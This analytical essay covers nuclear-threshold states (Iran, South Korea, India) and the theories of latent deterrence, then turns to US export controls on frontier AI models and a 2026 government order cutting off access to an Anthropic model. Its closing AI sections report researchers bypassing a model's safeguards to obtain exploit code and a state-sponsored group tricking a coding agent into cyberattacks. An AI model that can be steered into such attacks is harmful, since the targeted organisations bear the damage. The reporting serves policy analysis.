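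The pause may have ended partly because a successful programme creates pressure to finish it. Engineers want to test what they have designed, and politicians see that they have already borne many of the costs. Levite and Dalton cautiously suggest that this pressure influenced India's decision in 1998. Pakistan's progress also pushed India in that direction, as did negotiations on a global test ban, which threatened to close the option for good.

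India's history also shows why a test is a poor marker of how close a state is to having weapons. India tested first and built weapons more than a decade later. In 1977, before South Africa had produced any highly enriched uranium, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. South Africa didn't test, but it secretly built a handful of weapons.

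### Iran at 60 per cent

Iran has belonged to the non-proliferation treaty since 1970 and has no ally committed to defending it. The IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran insists that its nuclear work has always been peaceful. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent in exchange for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

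Iranian officials spoke openly about their progress. In a television interview in February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the country's atomic energy organisation, compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which reprints a Reuters dispatch, also describes the stockpile as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

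In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iranian enrichment to 20 per cent was a red line. Iran went far past it in 2021, but Levite and Dalton conclude that Israel attacked in 2025 only once it apparently believed that Iran was moving beyond the nuclear threshold. They argue that once a state has the material for a bomb, other governments judge the danger mainly by what they think its leaders intend.

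Israel attacked Iran during a dispute over inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day and they never got there, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American aircraft joined the bombing on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

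The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium survived the bombing, much of it perhaps in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the agency that threats and acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva ended on 26 February without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale.

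That war is still going on. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), a ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June that called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington waived sanctions without permanently ending them. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the US navy renewed its blockade of Iranian ports a week later. In November Iran's foreign minister said the uranium had to stay in the country. Iranian officials had earlier mentioned diluting it under IAEA supervision as a possible solution, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026).

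Iran and the United States are not now negotiating about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's foreign ministry refuses to discuss it until the war and the blockade end, according to India TV News' *Trump rules out deal with Iran*. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Trump told reporters on 1 December that "we don't think we need an agreement any longer".

Outsiders know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the first bombing. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so by then inspectors had missed about seventeen. The agency also does not know the location of the Isfahan plant, which Iran did not declare until 2025, or whether it contains nuclear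 material. Even a small plant could enrich Iran's uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade.

The bombing clearly set back Iran's ability to produce more enriched uranium. It is less clear whether it made an Iranian bomb less likely. Levite and Dalton observe that Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them exposed, especially when they compare themselves with North Korea, which built its weapons. The war also killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader whose religious ruling against nuclear weapons had given opponents of a bomb in Tehran an argument. Other governments may draw the opposite lesson and decide that coming close to a bomb is too dangerous.

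### Protectors, inspectors and intentions

| State | Protector or supplier | Inspection | Visible intent | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | American troops and guarantee | In the treaty from 1975; small experiments kept secret | Secret programme, public hints in 1975 | Stopped under American threat |
| Taiwan | American treaty until 1980, then American arms and fuel | Reactor inspected; reprocessing work hidden | Secret | Stopped in 1977 and 1988 |
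| Sweden | Neutral, with tacit American protection | Programme largely predated the treaty | Open political debate | Renounced the bomb in 1968 |
| Italy | NATO and the United States | Programme predated the treaty | Secret talks with allies | Joined nuclear sharing |
| India | No guarantor; imported reactor and fuel | Outside the treaty | A test in 1974 | Built weapons, tested again in 1998 |
| Iran | No guarantor; hostile to the United States | Inspected until June 2025, though with disputes | 60 per cent uranium and public boasts | Bombed in 2025, at war since 2026 |

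Dependence on the United States best fits the outcomes. The four states that wanted its protection stopped without anyone using force, and the two that did not depend on it carried on. But the four also stopped before any of them had enough material for a bomb, while Iran had enough for ten. A programme may be easier to stop at that early stage, whoever applies the pressure. Pakistan fits neither explanation well. It received large amounts of American aid in the 1980s and still developed the bomb, because Washington needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and was slow to use the leverage it had.

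Inspection gave states limited protection from attack. Inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel attacked, and they had published how much uranium enriched to 60 per cent it had. A state close to the bomb can use such reports to argue that it is obeying the rules, but its enemies can use the same figures to argue for a strike. Visible intent does not predict an attack. India showed its intent more openly than any of the others, and its punishment was mainly a loss of trade.

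Six cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters. Even if each of the three is reduced to a yes or a no, there are eight possible combinations, more than the number of cases. A list of famous cases also makes latency look more dangerous than it usually is, because dramatic episodes get more attention than quiet ones. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, have hosted enrichment plants for decades without provoking a crisis. A few cases can still disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. Iran's experience shows that a state is not necessarily safe because it stays in the treaty and stops short of a weapon, and the experience of South Korea and Taiwan shows that Washington does not always let its friends hedge.

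### Why so few states stayed at the threshold

Levite and Dalton offer three compatible explanations and do not claim to have proved any of them. The first is that protectors offered these states security in return for restraint, or forced restraint on them. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia received American guarantees, and Taiwan and Sweden received weaker ones. Moscow's protection may also have restrained its Warsaw Pact allies, though Moscow might not have tolerated a weapons programme anyway. Ukraine is a less encouraging example because it gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in 1994 for assurances that turned out to be weak.

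The second explanation is that staying at the threshold was a bad deal. Plutonium and enriched uranium keep for a long time, but plants age and specialists retire, so a government has to keep spending to stay there. It also needs spare or well-protected plants if the option is to survive an attack. Some leaders may have concluded that a finished weapon would bring little extra risk, as Pakistan's apparently did in 1998 and North Korea's in the 2000s. South Korea's leaders in the 1970s may have made a similar calculation and given up. This explanation is plausible, but it can account for both building a weapon and giving up, so it is hard to test unless you can estimate the costs and benefits before you know what the state did.

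The third explanation is domestic politics. In countries such as Japan and Sweden, many voters and politicians dislike nuclear weapons. Some leaders may also have feared that once they had assembled the scientists, factories and military staff needed to reach the threshold, they would be unable to stop there. India's path from 1974 to 1998 gives that fear some support.

### The idea returns among American allies

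If guarantees explain most of the restraint, doubts about them should revive interest in the bomb, and there have been signs of this since 2025. In Poland, President Karol Nawrocki has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". That could mean anything from hosting American or French weapons to building Polish ones. Poland has no nuclear power station yet, let alone an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so for many years its only realistic options will involve another country's weapons.

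Finland's parliament went further in law, though probably not in substance. In June 2026 it removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the country's nuclear energy legislation. Finland still belongs to the non-proliferation treaty, so the main practical effect is probably that NATO allies could bring their nuclear weapons onto Finnish territory. Japan is considering a similar change to its third principle.

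South Korea is the most serious case. In January 2023 then-president Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew, and a poll that year found more than 76 per cent of respondents in favour. Washington responded much as the first explanation would predict. That April South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build the bomb, and the United States promised more visible deployments. In July an American submarine able to carry nuclear missiles called at Busan. Even so, many politicians and some former officials now call for "nuclear latency", and openly say they mean the ability to make weapons.

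South Korea already has much of what it would need to deliver a bomb, including submarine-launched missiles. Estimates of how fast it could build one range from six months, according to one nuclear engineer in Seoul, to about three years. The six-month estimate is hard to believe because South Korea has no plant that makes weapons material. In November 2025 Washington said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there, but by July 2026 it had not given South Korea the kind of consent that Japan has. Levite and Dalton note that the public campaign for latency makes South Korea's interest in these technologies look less peaceful.

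## Does being close to the bomb bring bargaining power and security?

In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav general, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade, but no bomb. "The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence" (Fuhrmann, 2024) treats such threats as a common strategy and lists Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among the other states that have tried it. Political scientists disagree about whether it works. Some find that the ability to build a bomb makes a country safer, while others find that it mainly attracts pressure. The bombing of Iran is difficult for some of the first group to explain.

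### What a state can do with an unbuilt bomb

An ally that could build a bomb can ask for something in return for not building it, such as a firmer security guarantee, troops or arms. Political scientists call this compellence rather than deterrence, because the aim is to make another government do something, not to stop it from doing something. Levite and Dalton suggest that this leverage may be the main attraction of being at the nuclear threshold, but they doubt that anyone would make concessions without a credible commitment not to cross it.

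A state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if an enemy does something the state fears. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. If the state carried out the threat, the enemy would face another nuclear power, with less freedom to use force and a greater risk of accidents. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser said Egypt would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them, but Egypt had no plant that could have made his threat convincing. Most historians think Israel had a bomb by 1967, and Egypt never built one.

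Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, because the state would build a bomb after a war had started and then use it. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could have a crude device within a year, so an enemy expecting a long war with Japan would have to consider the possibility of a nuclear attack. A state may also benefit if its enemies suspect that it already has a bomb, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by doubt. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have one. Iraq was hurrying to finish a weapon by that April. The coalition still attacked in February and freed Kuwait within four days.

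All of these threats depend on reassurance. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will save them. A government that expects its neighbour to build a bomb whatever happens has no reason to hold back. Reassurance can also be useful at home, where leaders can tell hawks that the option remains open and everyone else that they have chosen not to use it.

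Levite and Dalton describe a more aggressive use of the threshold, which they call "offensive sanctuarization". A state sponsors or commits low-level violence and counts on the prospect of its bomb to limit retaliation. Analysts usually associate this behaviour with nuclear-armed countries such as Pakistan, but Levite and Dalton think Iran shows that a threshold state may be tempted to try it too.

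### Volpe's middle distance

Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, examines when a weaker state can win concessions from a superpower by threatening to build nuclear weapons, and finds that greater nuclear capability rarely brings a better bargain. The state has to convince the superpower both that it will build weapons if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. As its programme advances, the threat to build becomes more believable, but the promise to stop becomes less believable.

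A country with one research reactor can convincingly promise not to build a bomb, but it has little to threaten with. A country with weapons-grade metal and a tested detonator can make a serious threat, but others will suspect that it will build the bomb whatever they concede. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) describes a "sweet spot" between these extremes for a country seeking concessions from Washington.

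A simple curve illustrates the argument. Let x be a state's closeness to the bomb, from 0 for no relevant capability to 1 for a finished weapon. Suppose the other government believes the threat to degree x and the promise to degree 1 − x. A bargain needs both, so the curve is their product, x(1 − x). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Closeness to the bomb (x) | Threat (x) | Assurance (1 − x) | Leverage, x(1 − x) |
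| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Leverage peaks at x = 0.5, and a state at 0.9 has no more leverage than a state at 0.1. The peak's position depends on how quickly trust declines. If inspections slowed the decline, so that assurance was 1 − x², the peak would move to about 0.58 and be roughly 50 per cent higher. A hedger that accepts inspections could therefore get closer to the bomb and gain more leverage.

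Real programmes have no given value of x, but according to New Books Network's summary of the book, *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, the edges of the sweet spot correspond to the capacity to produce fissile material. Volpe's cases are Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. North Korea fits the argument fairly well. In 1994, when it could produce plutonium but had not tested a weapon, the United States and its allies promised it two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze. It obtained more oil through talks after its first test in 2006, but the talks broke down in 2008 over how to verify its promises.

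Four cases can show that the mechanism operates, but not how often. The reasoning also risks being circular, since an analyst who knows that a state won concessions may conclude that it was at the right distance from a bomb. Tying the sweet spot to fissile material reduces that risk, because inspectors can often observe production without knowing how the bargaining will end.

### When a rival would rather act early

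A rival may act early instead of bargaining. If it would lose L should the state acquire nuclear weapons, and it thinks this will happen with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is qL. If early action would remove the danger completely but bring a loss of c, the rival does better to act whenever c is less than qL. With L = 100 and c = 20, it acts once q exceeds 0.2, so it could attack a state that it thinks will most likely never build a bomb.

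Few attacks remove the danger completely. An attack that reduces the probability from q to r saves (q − r)L, so it is worthwhile only if c is less than that. A rival with the same costs that puts q at 0.3 would attack if it expected to reduce the probability to 0.05, but not if it expected to reduce it to 0.2. If bombing made the other side more determined to build a weapon, r could be higher than q, and the attack would leave the rival worse off even if c were zero.

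Levite and Dalton describe governments that put off a decision about a state nearing the nuclear threshold in the hope of better information. These governments usually reject force to keep the state from reaching the threshold, though they may hold it in reserve to stop the state from crossing. They fear escalation, but above all they fear that a successful strike would only delay a bomb or even speed up the decision to build one. Governments therefore consider attacks more often than they carry them out. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. In their statistical analysis, governments were more likely to consider an attack where the two countries had fought before, where their foreign policies diverged and where the target was highly autocratic.

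The rival acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. A state that others underestimate may have to advance its programme, or talk about it more, before anyone takes the threat seriously. If others overestimate a state's intentions, they may attack it even though it planned to stop.

This danger can make Volpe's sweet spot unsafe. Suppose the rival assumes that q is half of x. With the values above, it attacks once x passes 0.4, before the state reaches the best bargaining position at 0.5. If it assumes that q is only 0.3 times x, the state is safe until about 0.67. A programme that wins concessions from a trusting government could therefore provoke a more suspicious one to attack. Bargaining with an ally is safer because an ally is unlikely to attack, although it can threaten to withdraw its protection, as the United States did with South Korea.

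### Fuhrmann's conditions

Fuhrmann tries to explain why latent deterrence works only sometimes. One obstacle is the time it takes to build a bomb. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to worry about a weapon that does not exist, or may expect to win before the victim can build one. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. Leaders also care less about distant losses. A leader who discounted the future by 20 per cent a year would give a loss five years away about a third of the weight of an immediate one, and might expect to be out of office by then.

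Enemies may also doubt a state's threat to build a bomb, because building one is expensive and invites sanctions. The state can carry out the threat only once. Finally, trying to deter enemies this way may provoke a preventive attack or an arms race.

Many earlier critics emphasised these dangers, but mostly when discussing a different proposal. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell suggested that the nuclear powers dismantle their weapons and keep only the ability to rebuild them. The theorist Kenneth Waltz objected that in a crisis every state would rush to rearm before the others. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that leaders everywhere would be wise and far-sighted enough for the scheme to deter war. Their objections show that latency would be a poor substitute for an arsenal, but it could still give some protection to a country without nuclear weapons when others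 have them.

Fuhrmann argues that a state is more likely to gain bargaining power and security if it has an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its enemies know about. Such a plant saves years if the state decides to build a bomb. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, and the seven that succeeded took an average of fifteen years to build a large plant. The expense also shows that the state is serious about keeping the option of a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks Belgium could have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina in the early 1980s, but other governments worried only about Argentina, which, unlike Belgium, had an active programme.

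The stakes must also be high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japan's airspace in January 2006, nobody would have believed that Japan would build a bomb in response. That would be more believable if Japan faced an invasion.

The last condition is restraint, which a state can show by observing the non-proliferation treaty and by avoiding work on warhead explosives or a test site. Fuhrmann considers restraint essential for deterrence by proliferation, because a threat to build weapons is useless if everyone thinks the state will build them anyway. Restraint also makes a preventive attack less likely. But it weakens deterrence by doubt, since an enemy that is sure the state has no bomb may see an opportunity to attack.

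Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about what happens near the threshold. He predicts that a restrained state generally gains influence as it gets closer to the bomb, and that a plant able to supply material for at least one weapon brings more influence than laboratory work. Volpe thinks that once a state has produced fissile material, it would have to give up too much to signal restraint convincingly. Fuhrmann replies that treaties and visible abstention from weapons work can still be effective signals. In terms of the curve, he denies that assurance has to fall as x rises. If assurance stayed at 0.8 throughout, leverage would be 0.8x and keep growing almost until the state had a weapon.

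Japan's case supports Fuhrmann here, because Japan has tonnes of plutonium and most governments still believe its promises, while Iran's case supports Volpe. The contrast suggests that trust depends on a country's alliances and record as well as on its stock of nuclear material. However, Volpe studies demands for concessions, while Fuhrmann mostly studies deterrence, which only requires the other side to leave things as they are. That is easier to grant than a concession, so the best distance from the bomb may differ for the two purposes.

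### What the statistics show

In 2015, Fuhrmann and Tkach made systematic comparison possible with a dataset of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 32 countries, covering 1939 to 2012. It records where the plants were and when they operated, so researchers can identify the years in which a country was latent and check what happened to it. In a first analysis, they found that latent countries were less likely to be the targets of militarised disputes, which range from threats to the use of force.

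Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), which compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They predicted that latency would probably do Iran's economy and security more harm than good, even after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and used this to reassure critics of the agreement who feared that keeping some enrichment would make Iran more powerful.

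Fuhrmann now thinks it was unclear whether anyone could infer cause and effect from either study, including his own. In *Reaping Rewards* (2024), he uses a design that focuses on the moment when a country becomes latent. Researchers usually use such designs to imitate an experiment, comparing changes in that country with changes over the same years in similar countries that did not become latent. He examines four outcomes: fatal military disputes, international crises, other governments' foreign policy preferences, and deployments of American troops.

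Fuhrmann reports benefits mainly for restrained programmes. According to SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of his talk to a US defence research programme, adversaries are more likely to adopt policies that suit a latent state if it shows restraint. States that actively pursue weapons often face lasting opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. According to the publisher's description of Fuhrmann's book, also titled *Influence without Arms*, latency brings better deterrence but also conflict and arms races.

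These results partly reconcile the earlier ones. If states benefit from restraint but endanger themselves by rushing to build a bomb, a study that combines both kinds of programme could find an average effect that is close to zero or negative. But analysts then have to judge which programmes were restrained, which is harder than counting plants.

Fuhrmann himself predicts that the benefits of latency "may be small and inconsistently obtained", and small effects are hard to detect in so few countries. Suppose that the data cover 20 latent states for ten years each, and that a state normally has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal dispute in any year. You would expect about ten disputes if latency had no effect, and seven if it cut the risk by 30 per cent. But when the average is ten, seven or fewer will occur by chance about one time in five, so studies of this kind can reach different results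 even if none of them contains a mistake.

The original dataset also ends in 2012, before Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and contains few countries that stayed at the threshold for long. Fuhrmann adds twenty case studies to show what leaders thought. These studies can establish that leaders believed in latent deterrence, which helps explain why they paid for it. Showing that it worked requires evidence that an adversary considered an attack and held back because the country could build a bomb, and governments rarely record such decisions.

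### Which came first, the danger or the plant?

If latent countries have more disputes, the disputes may have caused the latency. Whitlark and Mehta found that lasting rivalries are among the main causes of latency, and weapons programmes often follow a serious threat. China pushed hard for the bomb after its confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1954 and 1955, and Iran began the military side of its programme during its war with Iraq.

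An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose threatened states have a dispute in 20 per cent of years and safe states in 5 per cent, and that latency reduces both risks by a quarter, to 15 and 3.75 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of latent states are threatened, compared with 20 per cent of other states. Latent states will then have disputes in 12.75 per cent of years and other states in 8 per cent. Someone comparing only these two rates would conclude that latency makes disputes about 60 per cent more likely, even though it reduces the risk by a quarter for threatened and safe states alike.

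The bias can also make latency look more protective than it is. Rich countries with strong allies find it easier to build an enrichment plant, and their enemies may leave them alone because of the allies rather than the plant. A dataset of plants will also miss countries whose programmes outsiders stopped before they had a working plant, even though their experience shows the risk of trying.

Researchers can adjust for wealth, alliances and past conflict, or compare a country with itself before and after it became latent, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as geography. Neither method fully accounts for a threat that grows just before the country starts building the plants that make it latent. For example, if more American troops arrive after an ally opens a reprocessing plant, Washington may have sent them in exchange for the ally not building a bomb, or both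 governments may be responding to a neighbour that has become more dangerous. Fuhrmann's design should reduce this problem, but it can work only if the countries he compares would have followed similar paths had none of them become latent.

### The strikes on Iran as a test

In his book, Fuhrmann argued that working enrichment plants make preventive strikes less attractive, because a country with such plants usually has many sites, may have secret ones and can move equipment between them. Its scientists' knowledge survives any bombing, and an attack on a working plant might spread radioactive material. Fuhrmann gave a talk on the advantages of restrained latency on 21 May 2025, and Israel attacked Iran 23 days later.

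Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants anyway in June 2025. Some of Fuhrmann's reasoning still looks sound, since most of the enriched uranium and much of the expertise apparently survived. The argument about contamination applies better to reactors than to enrichment plants, where the uranium gas offered less protection because it is mainly a chemical hazard close to the site. The attackers hit an unfinished reactor at Arak, which had no fuel in it, but spared the working power station at Bushehr.

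Fuhrmann could answer that Iran had not shown enough restraint, but that depends on how restraint is defined. Fuhrmann describes an unrestrained programme as one whose leaders have firmly decided to arm. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. On that assessment, Iran's programme was restrained, but its 60 per cent uranium and its officials' boasts made this hard to believe. The theory could reasonably require restraint to be visible, but analysts would have to decide what counts as visible before they know whether an attack followed. Otherwise, no attack could count against the theory.

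Volpe's argument fits Iran's diplomacy better. Iran obtained sanctions relief in 2015, but five rounds of talks with Washington in the spring of 2025, when its stockpile was much more dangerous, produced no agreement. The comparison is suggestive, but the American government had also changed.

Iran had also tried deterrence by proliferation, the threat to build a bomb in response to an attack. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened its existence. Israel attacked anyway, and Iran has not announced a bomb since. As Fuhrmann had warned, an attacker may prevent this response by destroying the nuclear plants first, though the country could still carry out its threat years later.

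Israel apparently believed that Iran was moving beyond the threshold, which is a rise in q in the condition above. Attacking had also become less dangerous for Israel. In 2024 it severely weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were Iran's main means of retaliation, and damaged Iran's air defences. Either change could have led Israel to attack, and because they came so close together, the attack is weak evidence about how much Iran's nuclear progress mattered.

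It is also unclear why Israel waited so long to attack. It may have feared pushing Iran into building a bomb, or it may have feared Hezbollah's rockets. Levite and Dalton consider it debatable whether Iran would have stayed at the threshold if nobody had bombed it. They propose that states with large enrichment or reprocessing programmes show a commercial need for them, keep their stocks within agreed limits and accept more scrutiny as they approach the threshold, so that other governments don't have to guess at their intentions.

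## Who decides which countries may use the strongest AI?

The American and Chinese governments decide, mostly through export controls and pressure on their own companies. No treaty governs the matter. Members of the non-proliferation treaty have a written right to peaceful nuclear technology, but no country has a comparable right to buy AI chips or use a foreign model. The American controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorises the president to regulate exports of technology and certain high-risk activities by Americans, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls and can change them without consulting any ally.

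The US government began by restricting sales of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. It then tried to control model weights, and in June 2026 it cut off access to models already running as commercial services. Customers can keep using chips and downloaded models after a government bans further exports, but they can lose access to a service within hours.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

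A week before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with favourable treatment for 18 "Tier 1" countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Germany. According to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications from the bottom tier, China and other states under American arms embargoes.

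Most countries fell in between, among them Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. BIS would normally approve their orders, but only up to a national allowance of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. The H100 was Nvidia's standard AI processor at the time. A government could double the allowance by agreeing on security terms with Washington. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier.

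The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it exempted open weights. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 30,000 H100s would take about three months to perform that many operations, and 50,000 would take about two. A country in the middle tier could therefore have trained one such model on its allowance if it had used nearly all of its new chips. It could not have kept up for long with American developers, who were already building clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

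Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the best AI away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia replied that the rule would do nothing for American security and would squander the country's technological lead. Several governments in the middle tier also objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. But the administration left the rule's text in the regulations for another eighteen months and did not say what would replace it.

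### From Mythos Preview to the June cut-off

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser and was too dangerous to release publicly. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity and technology companies, so that they could repair flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. At that point a private company was deciding who could use what was probably the world's strongest model.

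On 2 June the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the review can last up to 30 days, and the order expressly says that it creates no licensing requirement. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, including for European organisations, on the day the order was issued.

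A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that this was the first time ordinary customers could use a model of this class. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

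Three days later, at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

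The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The company also says that the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

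The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day interruption. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

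### Was the directive lawful?

BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that one of its products needs an export licence, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. It had already sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China, but according to HSF Kramer, June was the first time export controls were used to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Lutnick's letter invoked "emerging and foundational technologies", a category in the 2018 act.

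The order raised a legal difficulty because customers who query Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but never its weights. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity does not export anything if it sends the user no goods, software or technology. That advice concerned cloud computing, so it does not settle whether a model's answers can count as controlled technology. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied and negotiated. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the US government. The government lifted the order within days, so the case may never produce a ruling on the main question.

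During the dispute, Anthropic amended its privacy policy so that it may collect information about users' citizenship. In June the company had to cut off Americans along with everyone else, which gave American businesses a reason to want the order lifted. If developers can sort users by nationality, the US government could exclude foreigners next time without cutting off Americans, and such an order might last longer.

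### Voluntary reviews and approved customers

OpenAI went through a similar but quieter process. In late June the Trump administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations, according to press reports summarised by HSF Kramer. In July the press also reported that officials were approving lists of customers for new models. The White House said that companies took part voluntarily.

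This accurately describes the executive order, but by then every developer knew that Anthropic had shown its model to the government before release and still received an order three days afterwards. A company that declines a request can reasonably fear a letter. RUSI worries that without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone, and that a company in trouble with Washington has little power to refuse. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under published articles of the AI Act. Developers and foreign governments cannot read the American threshold.

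### The case for restricting access

The security argument is stronger than the June episode makes it look. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, up from almost none eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. If a developer sells such a model to anyone with a credit card, some of its customers will be attackers.

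Restricting access to a model denies attackers only the abilities that no freely available model provides, and tests in July suggest that the leading closed models still have some. The British and American testing institutes compared these models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test asked the models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so about twenty times on average. On a simulated network that would take an expert about twenty hours to cross, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It crossed the whole network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

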